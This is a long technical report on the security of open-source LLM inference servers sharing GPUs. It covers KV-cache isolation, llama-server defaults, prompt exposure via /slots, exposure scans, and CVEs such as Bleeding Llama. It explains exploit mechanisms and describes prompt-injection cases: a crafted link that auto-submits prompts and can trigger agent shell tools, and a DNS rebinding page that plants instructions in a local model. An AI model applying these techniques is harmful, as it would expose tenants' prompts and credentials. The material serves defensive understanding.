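# Serving large language models on shared GPUs: security of open-source inference servers and Kubernetes GPU sharing

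## How a language model server shares a GPU among its users

An inference server is a program that loads a language model and answers requests over a network. Organisations that want to keep their prompts in-house, or to avoid paying a provider for every request, usually run an open-source one. Two of these, llama-server and Ollama, read models in the GGUF file format. llama-server is the HTTP server included with the llama.cpp project, and Ollama is a program many people install on a single workstation. vLLM is a common choice for busier services.

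Language model servers normally run the model on a GPU, a processor that performs many calculations in parallel and has its own memory. A GPU large enough for a useful model is expensive, and one person typing questions leaves it idle most of the time, so organisations let many users and programs share it. A tenant is a user, team or customer whose data the system must keep from the others. Tenants' prompts may contain medical notes, contracts or source code, and on a shared GPU they are stored in the same physical memory. Whether one tenant can access another's prompts depends on which software keeps them apart, and for much of a request's path only the inference server does this.

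### From HTTP call to answer

llama-server receives requests as HTTP messages, the kind a browser sends to a website. According to llama.cpp's *llama-server Development Documentation*, each request gets its own thread, a strand of execution inside the server program. The thread unpacks the request, fits the conversation into the model's chat format and tokenises it, cutting the text into words or pieces of words and replacing each with a number. *A tour of llama.cpp's llama-server HTTP endpoints*, an April 2026 walk-through of a live server, shows "Hello, world!" turning into four numbers.

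The thread then places the task in a queue. A single separate thread runs the model for all users. It takes the task from the queue and moves it into a free slot, where llama-server processes the request. Each slot has its own sequence of tokens. A slot is assigned to a task rather than a user, so its next request may come from someone else.

The GPU handles each request in two phases. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt, many tokens at a time, and produces the first token of the answer. During decode, it produces the remaining tokens one by one, using each new token as input for the next step. In the live example, a five-token prompt took 119 milliseconds and an eight-token answer took 320 milliseconds. According to *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026), arithmetic speed limits prefill, while memory speed limits decode because every decode step reads back the stored results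 for all earlier tokens.

During prefill, the user waits for the first token of the answer. The delay between sending the request and receiving that token is called time to first token. Prefix caching shortens this delay by reusing stored results from an earlier request that began with the same tokens, so the server can skip processing that part of the prompt. Finished tokens go back through a second queue to the request's own HTTP thread, which formats and sends the reply.

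### Batching with other users' requests

Decoding for one user wastes most of a GPU's capacity. To compute a single token, the GPU has to read all the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. If ten users are waiting, one pass through the weights can produce a token for each of them, so servers combine requests into a batch. With continuous batching, the server updates the batch at every step, so new requests join as soon as there is room and finished ones leave without waiting for the longest answer. llama-server uses continuous batching by default, according to Debian's *llama-server* manual page.

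llama-server keeps one batch for all its slots. Before each pass it goes round the active slots and adds either the token that the slot produced last or the next stretch of its prompt. Slots can share a batch only if their settings are compatible. For example, two slots that use different LoRA adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust a model for a purpose) have to run in separate batches.

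vLLM does much the same, and Gordic, in *Inside vLLM*, describes the mechanics. The server strings the tokens of all current requests together into one long sequence and passes it through the model in one go. Position numbers and attention masks, which specify the tokens that each token may draw on, confine every request to its own text. Both are data that the server prepares for each pass. No hardware barrier separates one user's part of the sequence from another's, so the privacy of a request inside a batch rests on the server filling in these numbers correctly.

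### The KV cache and its size

A language model is a stack of layers. In most of today's models, each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. To process a later token, the layer compares it with the keys to find the relevant earlier tokens, then uses their values. A token's keys and values do not change once computed, so the server stores them in the KV cache. The cache spares the model from reprocessing the whole conversation for each new token, but it also keeps every user's conversation in GPU memory in numerical form.

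Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, a survey of more than thirty systems for managing this cache, give the standard formula for its size, here per token:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per value

The 2 stands for the key and the value. A KV head is one of several sets of keys and values that a layer keeps in parallel, and the head dimension is the length of each key and value.

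Llama 3.1 8B, a widely used model from Meta with eight billion weights, makes a convenient example. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives it 32 layers and 8 KV heads. Its model dimension of 4,096, divided over 32 attention heads, yields a head dimension of 128. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per value:

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token

That is 128 KiB for a token, which may be a single short word, and 128 MiB for 1,024 tokens. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) calculates a cache of 16.8 GB at 128,000 tokens, which is slightly more than the model's weights take up. Operators can shrink the cache by storing the values less precisely. *From LLM to Silicon* (2026) gives 64 KiB per token for the same model with 8-bit values and 32 KiB with 4-bit values.

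The formula holds up well in practice. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) reports a vLLM server that fitted 186,288 tokens into 25.58 GiB, or 143.98 KiB per token, where the formula predicts 144. In newer designs, only some layers keep a cache that grows with the text, so the formula must count only those layers. Qwen3.6-27B has 16 such layers out of 64, and *Minima-KV* (2026) calculates 65,536 bytes per token for it, half the figure for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Older models use more memory per token. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues), a study of prompt theft between users of one server, quotes roughly 1 MB per token, which is about right for Llama 2 13B, the model it tested, but about eight times too high for Llama 3.1 8B.

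The number of tokens a server can hold is the memory left after loading the weights, divided by the bytes each token takes. The weights of Llama 3.1 8B take about 16 GB at 16 bits, which leaves at most 8 GB on a 24 GB card. That is enough for about 60,000 tokens, shared across all users' conversations.

Servers deal with this scarcity by pooling cache memory among requests. vLLM divides the cache into blocks of 16 tokens, hands them out as requests grow and keeps a table of each request's blocks. When no blocks are free, it can interrupt a request, give its blocks to another and recompute the lost part later. llama-server used to give each slot a fixed share of the cache. In November 2025, the llama.cpp change *server : support unified cache across slots* (ggerganov, 2025) made four slots sharing one buffer the default. If the buffer fills, the server discards old sequences from idle slots.

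Pooling affects security in two ways. One user's heavy load can slow down another's answers, so delays can reveal information about other users' activity. Stored keys and values can also remain after the request that produced them finishes. An idle llama-server slot may keep its last conversation until the space is needed, and vLLM's freed blocks stay available for prefix caching until the server assigns them to new text.

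### Two kinds of sharing

Tenants can share a GPU in two ways, and the protection differs sharply between them.

Many users can send requests to one server process, which is a running program with its own memory. The operating system keeps processes out of each other's memory, but it does not separate users within a process. In llama-server, all threads can read the same memory, and a single thread runs the model for every prompt. vLLM can spread its work over several processes, but it divides the work by GPU, not by user. The GPU driver, the system software that controls the card, does not distinguish between users either. Only the server's own records (the slots, block tables, masks and routing of replies) link each piece of data to its user.

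*Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when those records are wrong. The researchers took control of a vLLM server through a known flaw and altered its records so that every request used the KV blocks of the first one. When two simulated users, Alice and Bob, introduced themselves to the model at the same moment, both received a reply that greeted Alice. The GPU carried out valid operations throughout. The test shows that nothing beneath the server would stop such a mix-up, though not that vLLM would cause one by itself, since the researchers had already broken into the server. Accidents of this general kind do occur. Shi and colleagues describe a 2023 caching bug that let some ChatGPT users see the chat titles and histories of others, which led OpenAI to take the service offline for repair.

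The other arrangement runs many server processes on one GPU. Two departments may each run their own llama-server on the same card, or a vLLM server may share one with an image-processing program. The operating system separates the tenants' main memory, and it can also separate their files if they run under different accounts. The driver separates their GPU memory. It holds state for each program using the GPU, called a CUDA context. *The CUDA Driver API*, part of NVIDIA's manual for its GPU programming platform, compares a context to a process on a CPU. Each context has its own address space, so the same address in two contexts refers to different places in memory.

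This protection covers little besides addresses. The processes still compete for the GPU's computing units, internal caches and total memory, and a failure in one can affect the others. MPS is NVIDIA's service for running work from several processes on a GPU at once. NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* explains that each process under MPS has an isolated address space, but a fatal fault in one forces every process on that GPU to exit.

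| | Many users on one server process | Many server processes on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Separates nothing between users | Separates main memory, and files if the accounts differ |
| GPU driver | Separates nothing between users | Separates GPU addresses, but not computing units or caches |
| Inference server | Separates slots, KV cache entries and replies | Separates its own users only |

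Many installations combine the two, with several servers on a card and dozens of users on each.

### Containers, pods and clusters

Larger organisations usually package each server as a container image, which bundles the program with all the files it needs. They run the image as a container, which is one or more processes with a restricted view of the machine's files, network and other processes. All containers on a machine normally share the GPU driver and the operating system kernel, which controls memory and hardware. A flaw in either can therefore let a process get around these restrictions.

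Kubernetes is the most widely used system for running containers on a group of machines, called a cluster. The smallest unit it schedules is a pod, which is one or more containers on the same machine. A pod gets a GPU through a device plugin, a program on each machine that reports the machine's GPUs and allocates them to pods. An administrator can let several pods share a GPU by having them take turns (time-slicing), running their work simultaneously (MPS), or dividing the hardware into parts (MIG).

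### Where an attacker can stand

Attacks on such a system start from one of four positions:

1. An outsider who can reach a port, the numbered network address at which a program accepts connections. The outsider has no account and no password. An open port may belong to the inference server's public interface, or to an internal channel that its developers meant only for their own components.
2. A legitimate user of the same server, who can send prompts and observe the answers and their timing. Wu and colleagues give their attacker exactly these powers, plus knowledge of the server's default behaviour and of the model's tokeniser, which is usually public.
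3. A program on the same GPU, running in its own process, container or pod. It may never contact the inference server at all. Its opportunities lie in the memory and hardware that both use.
4. The author of a model file or container image that the organisation downloads and runs. This attacker needs no access to the network, because the victim carries the file inside.

An attacker can move from one position to another. For example, an outsider who manages to run code inside an inference server then controls a program on its GPU and can access all the server's prompts.

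### How the industry labels and scores flaws

Most publicly known software flaws have a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, which consists of a year and a serial number. For example, CVE-2025-24357 is the vLLM flaw that Shi and colleagues used. Developers, administrators and researchers use the identifier to make sure they are discussing the same flaw, but it does not show how serious the flaw is.

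The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. The score is higher if an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network, needs no account or help from the victim, and can read data, change it or stop the service. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or more are critical. Advisories usually quote the base score, which describes the flaw in general and not a particular installation, so a 9.8 in a component that no attacker can reach may matter less than a 5.3 on a server open to the internet.

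Counts of CVEs need similar caution. Shi and colleagues found 31 for vLLM and 18 for PyTorch, the machine-learning library vLLM runs on, although PyTorch has about sixteen times as much code. TensorFlow, a rival library somewhat smaller than PyTorch, had 439. These counts depend on how hard people have looked for vulnerabilities and what each project chooses to report, as well as on the quality of the code. They also leave out settings that expose data by design, since a project may regard these as documented behaviour and never request a CVE identifier.

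## llama.cpp's HTTP server: default settings and exposed prompts

Settings that expose data by design decide much of llama-server's security. Whoever starts the program chooses who can connect, whether they need a key and how much they can see of other users' requests. Debian's manual page of August 2026 gives these defaults:

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Listening address | 127.0.0.1, which only the same machine can reach |
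| API key | None |
| Encryption | None until the operator supplies a certificate |
| Websites whose code may read the server's replies | All |
| Web interface | On |
| /slots monitoring page | On |
| Saving slots to disk | Off |
| Changing server-wide properties over the network | Off |
| Tools for AI agents | None |

Most of these defaults are reasonable for one person trying out a model on a laptop. They become risky when the operator changes the first one to let other people use the server but leaves the rest unchanged.

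### The listening address

By default, llama-server listens on 127.0.0.1, a machine's address for itself, so only programs on the same machine can connect. This is weak protection on a shared machine, because any user's programs can connect. Containers in the same Kubernetes pod also share the address. For tighter control, an operator can have llama-server listen on a Unix socket, a special file used in place of a network address, and set file permissions to limit who can connect.

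The address 0.0.0.0 makes the server listen on all the machine's addresses. The llama.cpp project's own Docker example uses it because a container normally has its own 127.0.0.1, and nothing outside the container could reach a server listening there. Docker then publishes the port by forwarding connections from the host machine to the container.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, a German guide to securing Ollama, explains that a port Docker publishes in the usual way is open to other machines, and that Docker's forwarding bypasses ufw, a common Linux firewall tool. An operator can therefore copy a standard example, block the port in ufw and still be running a public server. Publishing the port only on the host's 127.0.0.1 address avoids the problem, although before Docker 28.0.0, machines on the same local network segment could still reach the port.

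A server that listens only on 127.0.0.1 can also become public through a reverse proxy, which takes requests from the internet and passes them to a server behind it. Many operators run one, and the requests it forwards appear to come from the inference server's own machine. Cornelißen points out that the proxy example in Ollama's documentation only forwards requests, so operators have to add a login themselves. The same applies to llama-server when it has no API key.

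### What an API key protects

An API key is a secret string that a client sends with each request. Once the operator sets one, llama-server rejects requests that lack it, except those for the health check, the list of models, and the web interface's files. Someone without the key can still discover that llama-server is running and which model it offers, but cannot send prompts or open /slots.

The operator can set several keys, for example one for each department, which makes it easier to withdraw one. Keys keep outsiders out, but they do not protect one tenant's data from another tenant, because the server only checks that a key is on its list. It then treats all keys alike and does not record which slot belongs to which key. The project's README, in Debian's copy, lists "Parallel decoding with multi-user support" among the server's features, but this refers only to batching several people's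 requests.

Encryption in llama-server is set separately from the API key. Without a certificate, prompts, answers and the key cross the network in readable form, so operators who serve other machines usually have a reverse proxy handle encryption. The key protects only llama-server's own port. llama.cpp's RPC server, which lets a model run across several machines, is a separate program and has no key.

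### Web pages that reach a local server

When a user visits a website, the site's code runs in their browser and can try to contact programs on their machine. Browsers normally let this code send certain requests to other addresses but stop it from reading the replies. Cross-origin resource sharing (CORS) lets a server choose which sites can read its replies.

llama-server lifts it for all sites by default. A web page that the user happens to have open could then send prompts to a llama-server on 127.0.0.1 and read the answers, unless the browser steps in. (Recent versions of Chrome ask the user before a public site may contact the local network.) The default also allows the browser to attach stored credentials, such as cookies. An API key is a good defence here, because the browser does not attach it automatically and the hostile page would have to know it.

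Stricter CORS rules would offer limited protection because an attack called DNS rebinding can bypass them. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes such an attack on a setup where NVIDIA's NemoClaw software uses an Ollama server on Windows. The owner of a website changes the address behind the site's name after the page has loaded. The browser then treats the local server as part of the same site, so CORS no longer applies. Because Ollama's interface did not require authentication, the page could plant lasting instructions in the user's model.

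### Agent tools and the link that submits a prompt

llama-server has an experimental set of tools with which a model can act on the machine it runs on. They can search, read, write and edit files and run shell commands. By default the tools are off, and Debian's manual page warns "do not enable in untrusted environments". When an operator turns them on, the server narrows its CORS rule to pages from the same machine. The tools run directly on the host unless the operator assigns them a Docker container.

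When the tools are on, a prompt can lead to commands that run with the server's own permissions. On a shared server, those permissions may extend to every tenant's model files, logs and saved conversations. It then matters much more who can submit a prompt, and in July 2026 a security researcher found that prompts could come from an unexpected source.

Corona (2026), in *User prompt injection (CSRF) of the llama-server's Web UI (llama.cpp)*, showed that a link to the web interface could contain a message. When the user followed the link, the interface opened a new conversation and submitted the message without asking. This is cross-site request forgery, in which an attacker gets the victim's browser to send a request that the victim did not intend. An API key does not prevent this if the user has already entered it in the interface, because the browser sends it with the request. The narrower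 CORS rule should not prevent it either, since the request comes from the server's own page.

When the tools are enabled, the consequences Corona lists include running arbitrary commands and stealing data. Otherwise, the model only answers a stranger's question in the victim's browser. By default, the interface asks the user to approve each use of a tool, but it also offers to approve a tool permanently, and a user who has accepted that offer gets no warning. Corona recommends disabling the web interface or leaving the tools off or, if both are needed, keeping the confirmation and running the server in a sandbox.

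Slot saving is off by default. If the operator names a directory for it, clients can have the server write a slot's KV cache to a file and load it later, which avoids processing a long prompt twice. The file also contains the conversation's tokens, so anyone who can read it and has the model's tokeniser can recover the text. Slots have no owners, so the server does not check whether a client who saves or loads a conversation is the person who wrote it. Another option, also off by default, writes prompts to a directory for debugging. With either option, text that would otherwise be held only in memory stays on disk until someone deletes it.

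### The /slots page

llama-server's /slots monitoring page shows what each slot is doing, so operators can see how busy the server is. Originally it also showed the full prompt in every slot, and it was on by default. Without an API key, anyone who could connect to the server could read other people's prompts. Setting an API key restricted the page to the server's users, but they could still read each other's prompts.

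In October 2024 the developers turned the page off by default, with llama.cpp change #9776. The documentation described the page as a debugging aid and advised strongly against using it in production. On 31 August 2025 they turned it back on, with change #15630, in a version meant to be secure. The page now leaves out the text. A server's exposure therefore depends on its age:

| Version of llama-server | /slots by default | Prompt text on the page |
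|---|---|---|
| Before October 2024 | On | Yes |
| October 2024 to 30 August 2025 | Off | Yes, if the operator turns the page on |
| Since 31 August 2025 | On | Only with a debug variable |

By default, the page currently shows each slot's ID, how much text it can hold and whether it is busy. It also shows the ID of the slot's latest task, the sampling settings (such as temperature, which controls how random the answer is), how many tokens the model has generated and how many more it may generate. In May 2026 the developers added further token counts. If the operator sets the environment variable LLAMA_SERVER_SLOTS_DEBUG, the page again includes the text of the prompt and the answer.

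This solves the main problem, since developers now have to enable the prompt text explicitly. The page is still a side channel, however. Someone who keeps reloading it can see when other users are active and how long their answers are, and unusual sampling settings may reveal which application sent a request. The token counts make these observations more precise. They resemble the cache_n field in the server's replies, which can help an attacker recover prompts from a shared cache. Operators who do not need the page can switch it off. Setting the debug variable on a shared server brings back the original problem, because every key holder can open the page.

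### UpGuard's scan of March 2025

The security company UpGuard (2025) measured how many llama.cpp servers exposed prompts. Its researchers sent read-only requests to /slots and to /props, which describes the model and its settings. They submitted no prompts and avoided every function that might disturb a server.

At any given time, UpGuard found about 400 llama.cpp servers exposed to the internet. Just over half responded on /props, and 117, or a little under a third, responded on /slots, which shows prompts. Of the servers that responded on /slots, 44 had no prompt on record and 50 showed the same question about the uncertainty principle, which UpGuard describes as a default question for testing models. A handful of others contained routine material such as quiz questions and public documents, and UpGuard found no corporate data.

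Three servers held much longer prompts from chatbots for sexual role-play. Two of these received new prompts frequently, so the researchers read their /slots pages once a minute for 24 hours. They collected 952 distinct messages, about 40 an hour, and compared the first 100 characters to sort them into 108 scenarios, five of which involved fictional children. The count is probably somewhat low, because they would have missed any prompt that appeared and was replaced between readings. These two servers were of one kind and are not representative of the rest.

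At the time of the scan, /slots had been off by default for five months, but UpGuard found it open on more servers than it expected. UpGuard published no version numbers that would explain the result, so any explanation is an inference.

Old versions probably account for part of this. A server installed before October 2024 kept the old default until its operator updated it, and operators are slow to do this. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports measurements by Censys, an internet-scanning company, of exposed servers running Jenkins, a tool for building and testing programs. Each month, 5% to 9% of them moved to newer versions. If llama-servers were updated at the same pace, 62% to 77% of those installed before the change would still have run an old version five months later.

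There may have been too few older installations to account for all 117, however. In 2024 Trend Micro found only 80 exposed llama.cpp servers, 57 of them apparently without authentication, so there would be a shortfall even if all 80 had stayed online unchanged. Trend Micro thought its count was probably low, so older installations could still be the whole explanation, but the shortfall suggests that newer ones contributed too. Some operators may have turned the page on to monitor their servers, or used a launch script that did so. Others may have installed an old version from an old container image.

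UpGuard took the 50 identical questions as a sign that the owners were testing their models. The questions could also have come from a single outsider who sent the same test question to every open server. That question would have replaced whatever prompt the page had shown before, so some of the seemingly unused servers may have had real users.

### Exposed servers in 2026

llama-server accounts for a small share of the model servers open to the internet. UpGuard put the number of exposed Ollama servers at about 20,000 when it published its results in July 2025, almost three times as many as two months earlier. Like llama-server, Ollama listens on 127.0.0.1 after installation and requires no login, so the same mistakes expose it. Scans in 2026 mostly looked at Ollama or at AI software in general, and their totals vary enormously because they counted different things.

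LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) counts Ollama servers that answered requests from strangers, using a scanner that searches the internet continuously. The security company Rapid7 ran its own scan for such servers on 10 November, and Cornelißen reports the results. A joint project by Censys and the research group behind SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* found a much larger number. That project recorded hosts over many months, so its total includes machines that were online only briefly and may count a home computer again each time its address changes. According to SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread*, 48% of these hosts offered tool calling, which lets a model request actions from other programs.

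Other scans covered more than Ollama. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports a search by the company Mysterium VPN for AI endpoints, which are network addresses where AI software responds to requests. Censys's annual report counted addresses that exposed any of 44 AI-related products.

| Scan | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid7, in Cornelißen | Open Ollama servers, 10 November 2026 | 7,675 |
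| LeakIX | Ollama servers without authentication, February 2026 | 12,269 |
| Mysterium VPN, in Paganini | Exposed AI endpoints, September 2026 | 36,769 |
| SentinelLABS and Censys, in SC Media | Ollama hosts seen over many months | 175,000 |
| Censys, in Pogorelec | Addresses exposing any of 44 AI products, July 2026 | 267,915 |

The Censys total had risen by 63% in nine months, from 164,088 in October 2025. It is a poor guide to the number of exposed model servers, because 113,926 of the addresses belong to n8n, a workflow automation program. Hinton (2026), in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers*, names OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own machines, as the next most common product. OpenClaw had no control panel to expose until January 2026, so some of the growth comes from a product that could not have appeared in the October count. Hinton also repeats the Censys report's caution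 that exposure alone does not prove that a system is vulnerable or that anyone has broken into it.

Only 2% of the endpoints in Mysterium VPN's data had an HTTP authentication gate, a check that the web server makes before it answers. Some of the others may still have been protected, since a program can answer anyone who connects but require a login before it does anything useful. The 2% figure also does not show how many endpoints would have shown a stranger another person's prompts, which is what UpGuard measured.

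A scan's results also depend on which hosts it covers. Censys scans the whole IPv4 address range, so it finds servers that have no domain name. The security company Intruder instead searched public logs of website certificates for domain names beginning with words like "ai" or "llm", which gave it just over 2 million hosts. This method is likely to favour organisations that give their servers domain names. It would miss many of the hobbyists' machines that made up much of UpGuard's sample, judging by the scattered ownership of their addresses.

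### Signs of outsiders

Rapid7's scan stands out because it looked for evidence that outsiders had already used the servers. Ollama lets anyone who can reach it download or create models, which then appear in its model list. Rapid7 read these lists and found such evidence on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers (54.8%).

The most common sign, found on 3,091 servers, was a model name used as a marker, which sometimes included the server's own address. Models had been loaded from a bare IP address on 1,817 servers and from free tunnels or throwaway storage sites on 1,721. A server could show more than one of these signs. An outsider who gets a server to load a model from their address learns that the server accepts commands and can make outbound connections. Some markers from June were still there in November, which suggests that the owners had not checked their model lists for five months.

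On 55 servers, the model names contained encoded file paths, including paths to password files and cloud credentials. These paths show what the intruders were after, but not that they obtained it. Rapid7 did not know which versions of Ollama the servers ran.

The 54.8% could be too high or too low, because an owner may have added an odd-looking model and an intruder can delete an entry after using it. Rapid7 sent no prompts, so it could not measure some of the potential harm. For example, 79% of the servers listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's paid cloud service. If a server is signed in to its owner's account, a stranger could use that account without exploiting any flaw, but the model lists don't show how many servers were signed in.

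*What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoy servers that the fraud-detection company Vectoral put online in late October 2026. They imitated misconfigured installations of Ollama, vLLM and LiteLLM, a program that passes requests on to model services. The first malicious request came within five hours. Over four weeks, the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses.

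Only about 6% of those addresses sent a request asking a model to generate anything. Roughly three quarters of the requests were for information about the server, such as its list of models or software version. That fits the markers Rapid7 found, which look like they were left by people cataloguing servers for later use. None of the decoys imitated llama-server. Similar requests to a real llama-server would leave fewer traces, because a stranger's prompt stays in a slot only until the next request replaces it.

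## Memory errors in Ollama and llama-server

A server without a login lets strangers use its intended functions. A memory error can let them do more, such as reading other users' prompts or, at worst, taking control of the program. These errors also matter on servers that outsiders cannot reach, because a tenant with a valid key can often exploit them.

### Reading the wrong memory

A program's main memory is a long row of numbered bytes. When the program needs to store data such as an incoming prompt, it reserves a block of bytes in an area called the heap, then frees the block when it has finished. Blocks often lie side by side, and nothing in them shows which user the data belongs to.

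In an out-of-bounds read, the program reads past the end of a block of memory. Suppose a block holds 100 bytes, but the program reads 1,000 because a file gave the wrong length. The other 900 bytes come from the memory after the block. An out-of-bounds write overwrites the neighbouring data. If that data includes the address of the code to run next, an attacker may be able to make the program run code of their choice.

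In a use-after-free, the program frees a block of memory but keeps its address, and later reads from that address as if the block were still allocated. By then, the same bytes may hold part of another request.

An inference server keeps text from many users in one heap, and each step in preparing a prompt can leave another copy there. Programs rarely erase memory when they free it, so text from finished requests can remain until new data overwrites it. The operating system does not stop a stray read because all of this memory belongs to the same process.

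llama.cpp is written mainly in C and C++, which leave it to the programmer to check that a read stays within its block of memory. Ollama is written mainly in Go, which normally checks this automatically and stops the program if a read would go too far.

### Bleeding Llama

Ollama nevertheless had an out-of-bounds read, CVE-2026-7482, which the data security company Cyera found and named Bleeding Llama. Go's "unsafe" feature lets programmers bypass the language's checks. According to Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), the flaw was in the only place where Ollama used this feature.

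The flaw was in how Ollama converted GGUF files. A model's weights are stored in tensors, tables of numbers with one or more dimensions. A GGUF file starts with a header that gives the format version, the number of tensors and some facts about the model, such as how it stores its numbers. A list then gives each tensor's name, dimensions and number format, and the position of its data in the file. Anyone can write such a file by hand, so the listed dimensions may not match the amount of data that follows.

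Ollama lets a client upload a GGUF file and create a model from it. The client can also ask for the weights in another number format, usually to make the model smaller. To convert the weights, Ollama multiplied each tensor's declared dimensions to get the number of values, then read that many from the uploaded data without checking that the data contained enough. If the declared dimensions were too large for the data, Ollama read into the neighbouring heap memory, treated the bytes there as weights and saved them in the new model file.

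Cyera demonstrated this on an Ollama server that three people were using from their own machines. The new model file contained users' prompts, other models' system prompts (an operator's standing instructions to a model) and the server's environment variables. Environment variables are settings that a program receives when it starts, and they often include passwords and API keys.

At that point the leaked data was still on the victim's server, but a second missing check let the attacker retrieve it. Ollama can upload a model to a registry, a server that distributes models, and it takes the registry's address from the model's name. It accepted names that pointed to any web server, so the attacker could have Ollama upload the model to a machine they controlled. The attack took three requests, none of which required a login.

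The demonstration shows somewhat less than the leak of the entire process memory that Cyera describes. The conversion read forward from the uploaded data, so one attempt returned whatever came next in memory. An attacker could repeat the attempt, though, and on a busy server the results would change each time. The conversion read main memory, so it could not reach a KV cache in GPU memory.

Cyera's estimate of 300,000 exposed servers is also well above the totals in most of the scans described earlier. A standard installation listens only on 127.0.0.1, although Cyera states that it listens on all addresses. These points matter little inside an organisation, where any employee who could reach a shared Ollama server could have read colleagues' prompts. In its later advisory, Cyera also warns teams that connect coding agents to Ollama, because the contents of files those agents open pass through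 the same memory.

### A fix without a warning

Cyera reported the flaw on 2 February 2026. On 25 February, Ollama's developers acknowledged it and shared a fix, which compares the number of values with the size of the data before converting anything. Ollama released the fix in version 0.17.1 the same day, according to NewMaxx's *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (2026). The official description of the flaw, quoted in The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026), lists all earlier versions as affected.

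The flaw still had no CVE identifier. The developers asked Cyera to request one, and the next day Cyera warned them that users would not know the update was urgent unless the project labelled it as a security fix. Cyera applied on 2 March to MITRE, the organisation that runs the CVE system, but had no result by 26 April. It then asked Echo, a company that can also assign identifiers, and received one within two days. The CVE record appeared on 1 May, and Cyera published its article the next day.

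The corrected code was therefore available for 65 days while the flaw had no public identifier. Many security scanners rely on CVE records, so they would not have reported the flaw. Anyone who compared the old and new code could have found the missing check.

Updating does not undo an earlier leak, so Cyera advises operators whose servers were open to the internet to replace any passwords and keys the process could read. It also recommends an authentication proxy and strict limits on outgoing connections. The proxy would protect tenants from each other only if it also restricted model creation and uploads to administrators.

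### Earlier errors in reading GGUF files

llama.cpp has had similar flaws in its own GGUF code since at least 2024. Many involve integer overflow. A program stores each number in a fixed number of bits, and a result that does not fit can wrap round to a small one, as a car's mileage counter returns to zero. If a program calculates how much memory it needs from sizes given in a file, a huge result may become a tiny one. The program then reserves a small block and writes a large amount of data into it.

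*CVE-2024-21825*, from Cisco's security research group Talos, describes an overflow of this kind that could let a GGUF file run code. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) describes another, which the developers fixed in July 2025, but the fix missed some of the affected calculations. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026) describes the remaining flaw, which the developers fixed in build b8146 (llama.cpp numbers its builds in sequence). Vulners' *CVE-2026-33298* describes a flaw in an existing size check. A file with certain tensor dimensions could make the calculated size too small and so pass the check.

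An attacker normally has to persuade a llama-server operator to load a malicious model file, whereas anyone who can reach an Ollama server can supply one directly. The llama.cpp maintainers recommend running models from unknown sources only in a sandbox, such as a container or virtual machine. A sandbox protects the rest of the machine, but not the prompts in the server's own memory.

### llama-server's sleep mode

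Cyera also examined llama.cpp. *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026) describes ten flaws, two of them in llama-server's sleep mode. If an operator turns this mode on, the server unloads the model after a set time without requests and reloads it when the next request arrives. This lets several models take turns using a shared GPU's memory. The developers added sleep mode on 21 December 2025, in build b7492.

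Two of the server's threads matter here. The request thread tokenises text with the model's vocabulary, the list that assigns a number to each piece of text. The main thread, which runs the model, also decides when the server goes to sleep. The error occurs when their work overlaps in this order:

1. A request arrives just before the idle time runs out. The request thread checks that the server is awake and carries on.
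2. The request thread unpacks the request, which takes longer if the request is large. Nothing prevents the server from going to sleep in the meantime.
3. The idle time runs out. The main thread unloads the model and frees the memory that holds the vocabulary.
4. The request thread starts tokenising and reads the vocabulary at its old address, which the main thread did not clear.

The check in the first step only shows that the model was loaded at that moment. To read the vocabulary safely, the request thread would also have to keep the model in memory until it had finished using the vocabulary.

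CVE-2026-43631 covers the general form of this flaw. CVE-2026-43632 covers six functions, including those that tokenise text and count tokens, that read the vocabulary without going through the server's task queue. Bypassing the queue makes the overlap easier to produce. The same repair would fix both flaws.

### How far the attack went

When the request thread reads the freed memory, the server often crashes, which interrupts all its users. An attacker can try to do more than crash the server by sending other requests at the same time, hoping it will store their contents in the memory it has just freed. Tokarev and Itach did this on Linux. In about one attempt in 100, their data landed in the right place and the server tried to read from an address they had chosen, which is as far as they took the attack.

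The server did not send back what it read, so this controlled read did not leak anyone's data, but it could be a step towards running code. To take over the server, an attacker would still have to find where the program's code is in memory, which the operating system randomises, and build a false vocabulary that lets the tokeniser continue. Tokarev and Itach did neither. Cyera's *Local AI Security Fragility* reasonably describes the result as a foundation for moving from a crash towards control.

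The official record of the first flaw, VulnCheck's *llama.cpp b7492–b9060 Use-After-Free RCE via llama-server* (2026), makes the stronger claim that it allows attackers "to execute arbitrary code". For the second flaw, VulnCheck mentions only "a crash or potential code execution", although the cause is the same. Both flaws score 9.2 under CVSS 4.0 and 8.1 under CVSS 3.1. In August, the US cybersecurity agency CISA noted in each record that it knew of no exploitation.

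The attack is also hard to time. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43631*, the request has to arrive in the narrow window when the server is going to sleep. On a busy server, other users' requests keep the model loaded. With an idle time of five minutes, 100 attempts would take more than eight hours, and the operator might notice the crashes. Tokarev and Itach advise operators to treat repeated crashes after idle periods as a possible sign of this attack.

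An API key should keep outsiders, but not tenants, from attempting an attack. Leaving sleep mode off avoids both flaws. To free GPU memory, an operator can instead stop the whole server process, because the operating system then ends the process's threads as well as freeing its memory.

### Cyera's other findings

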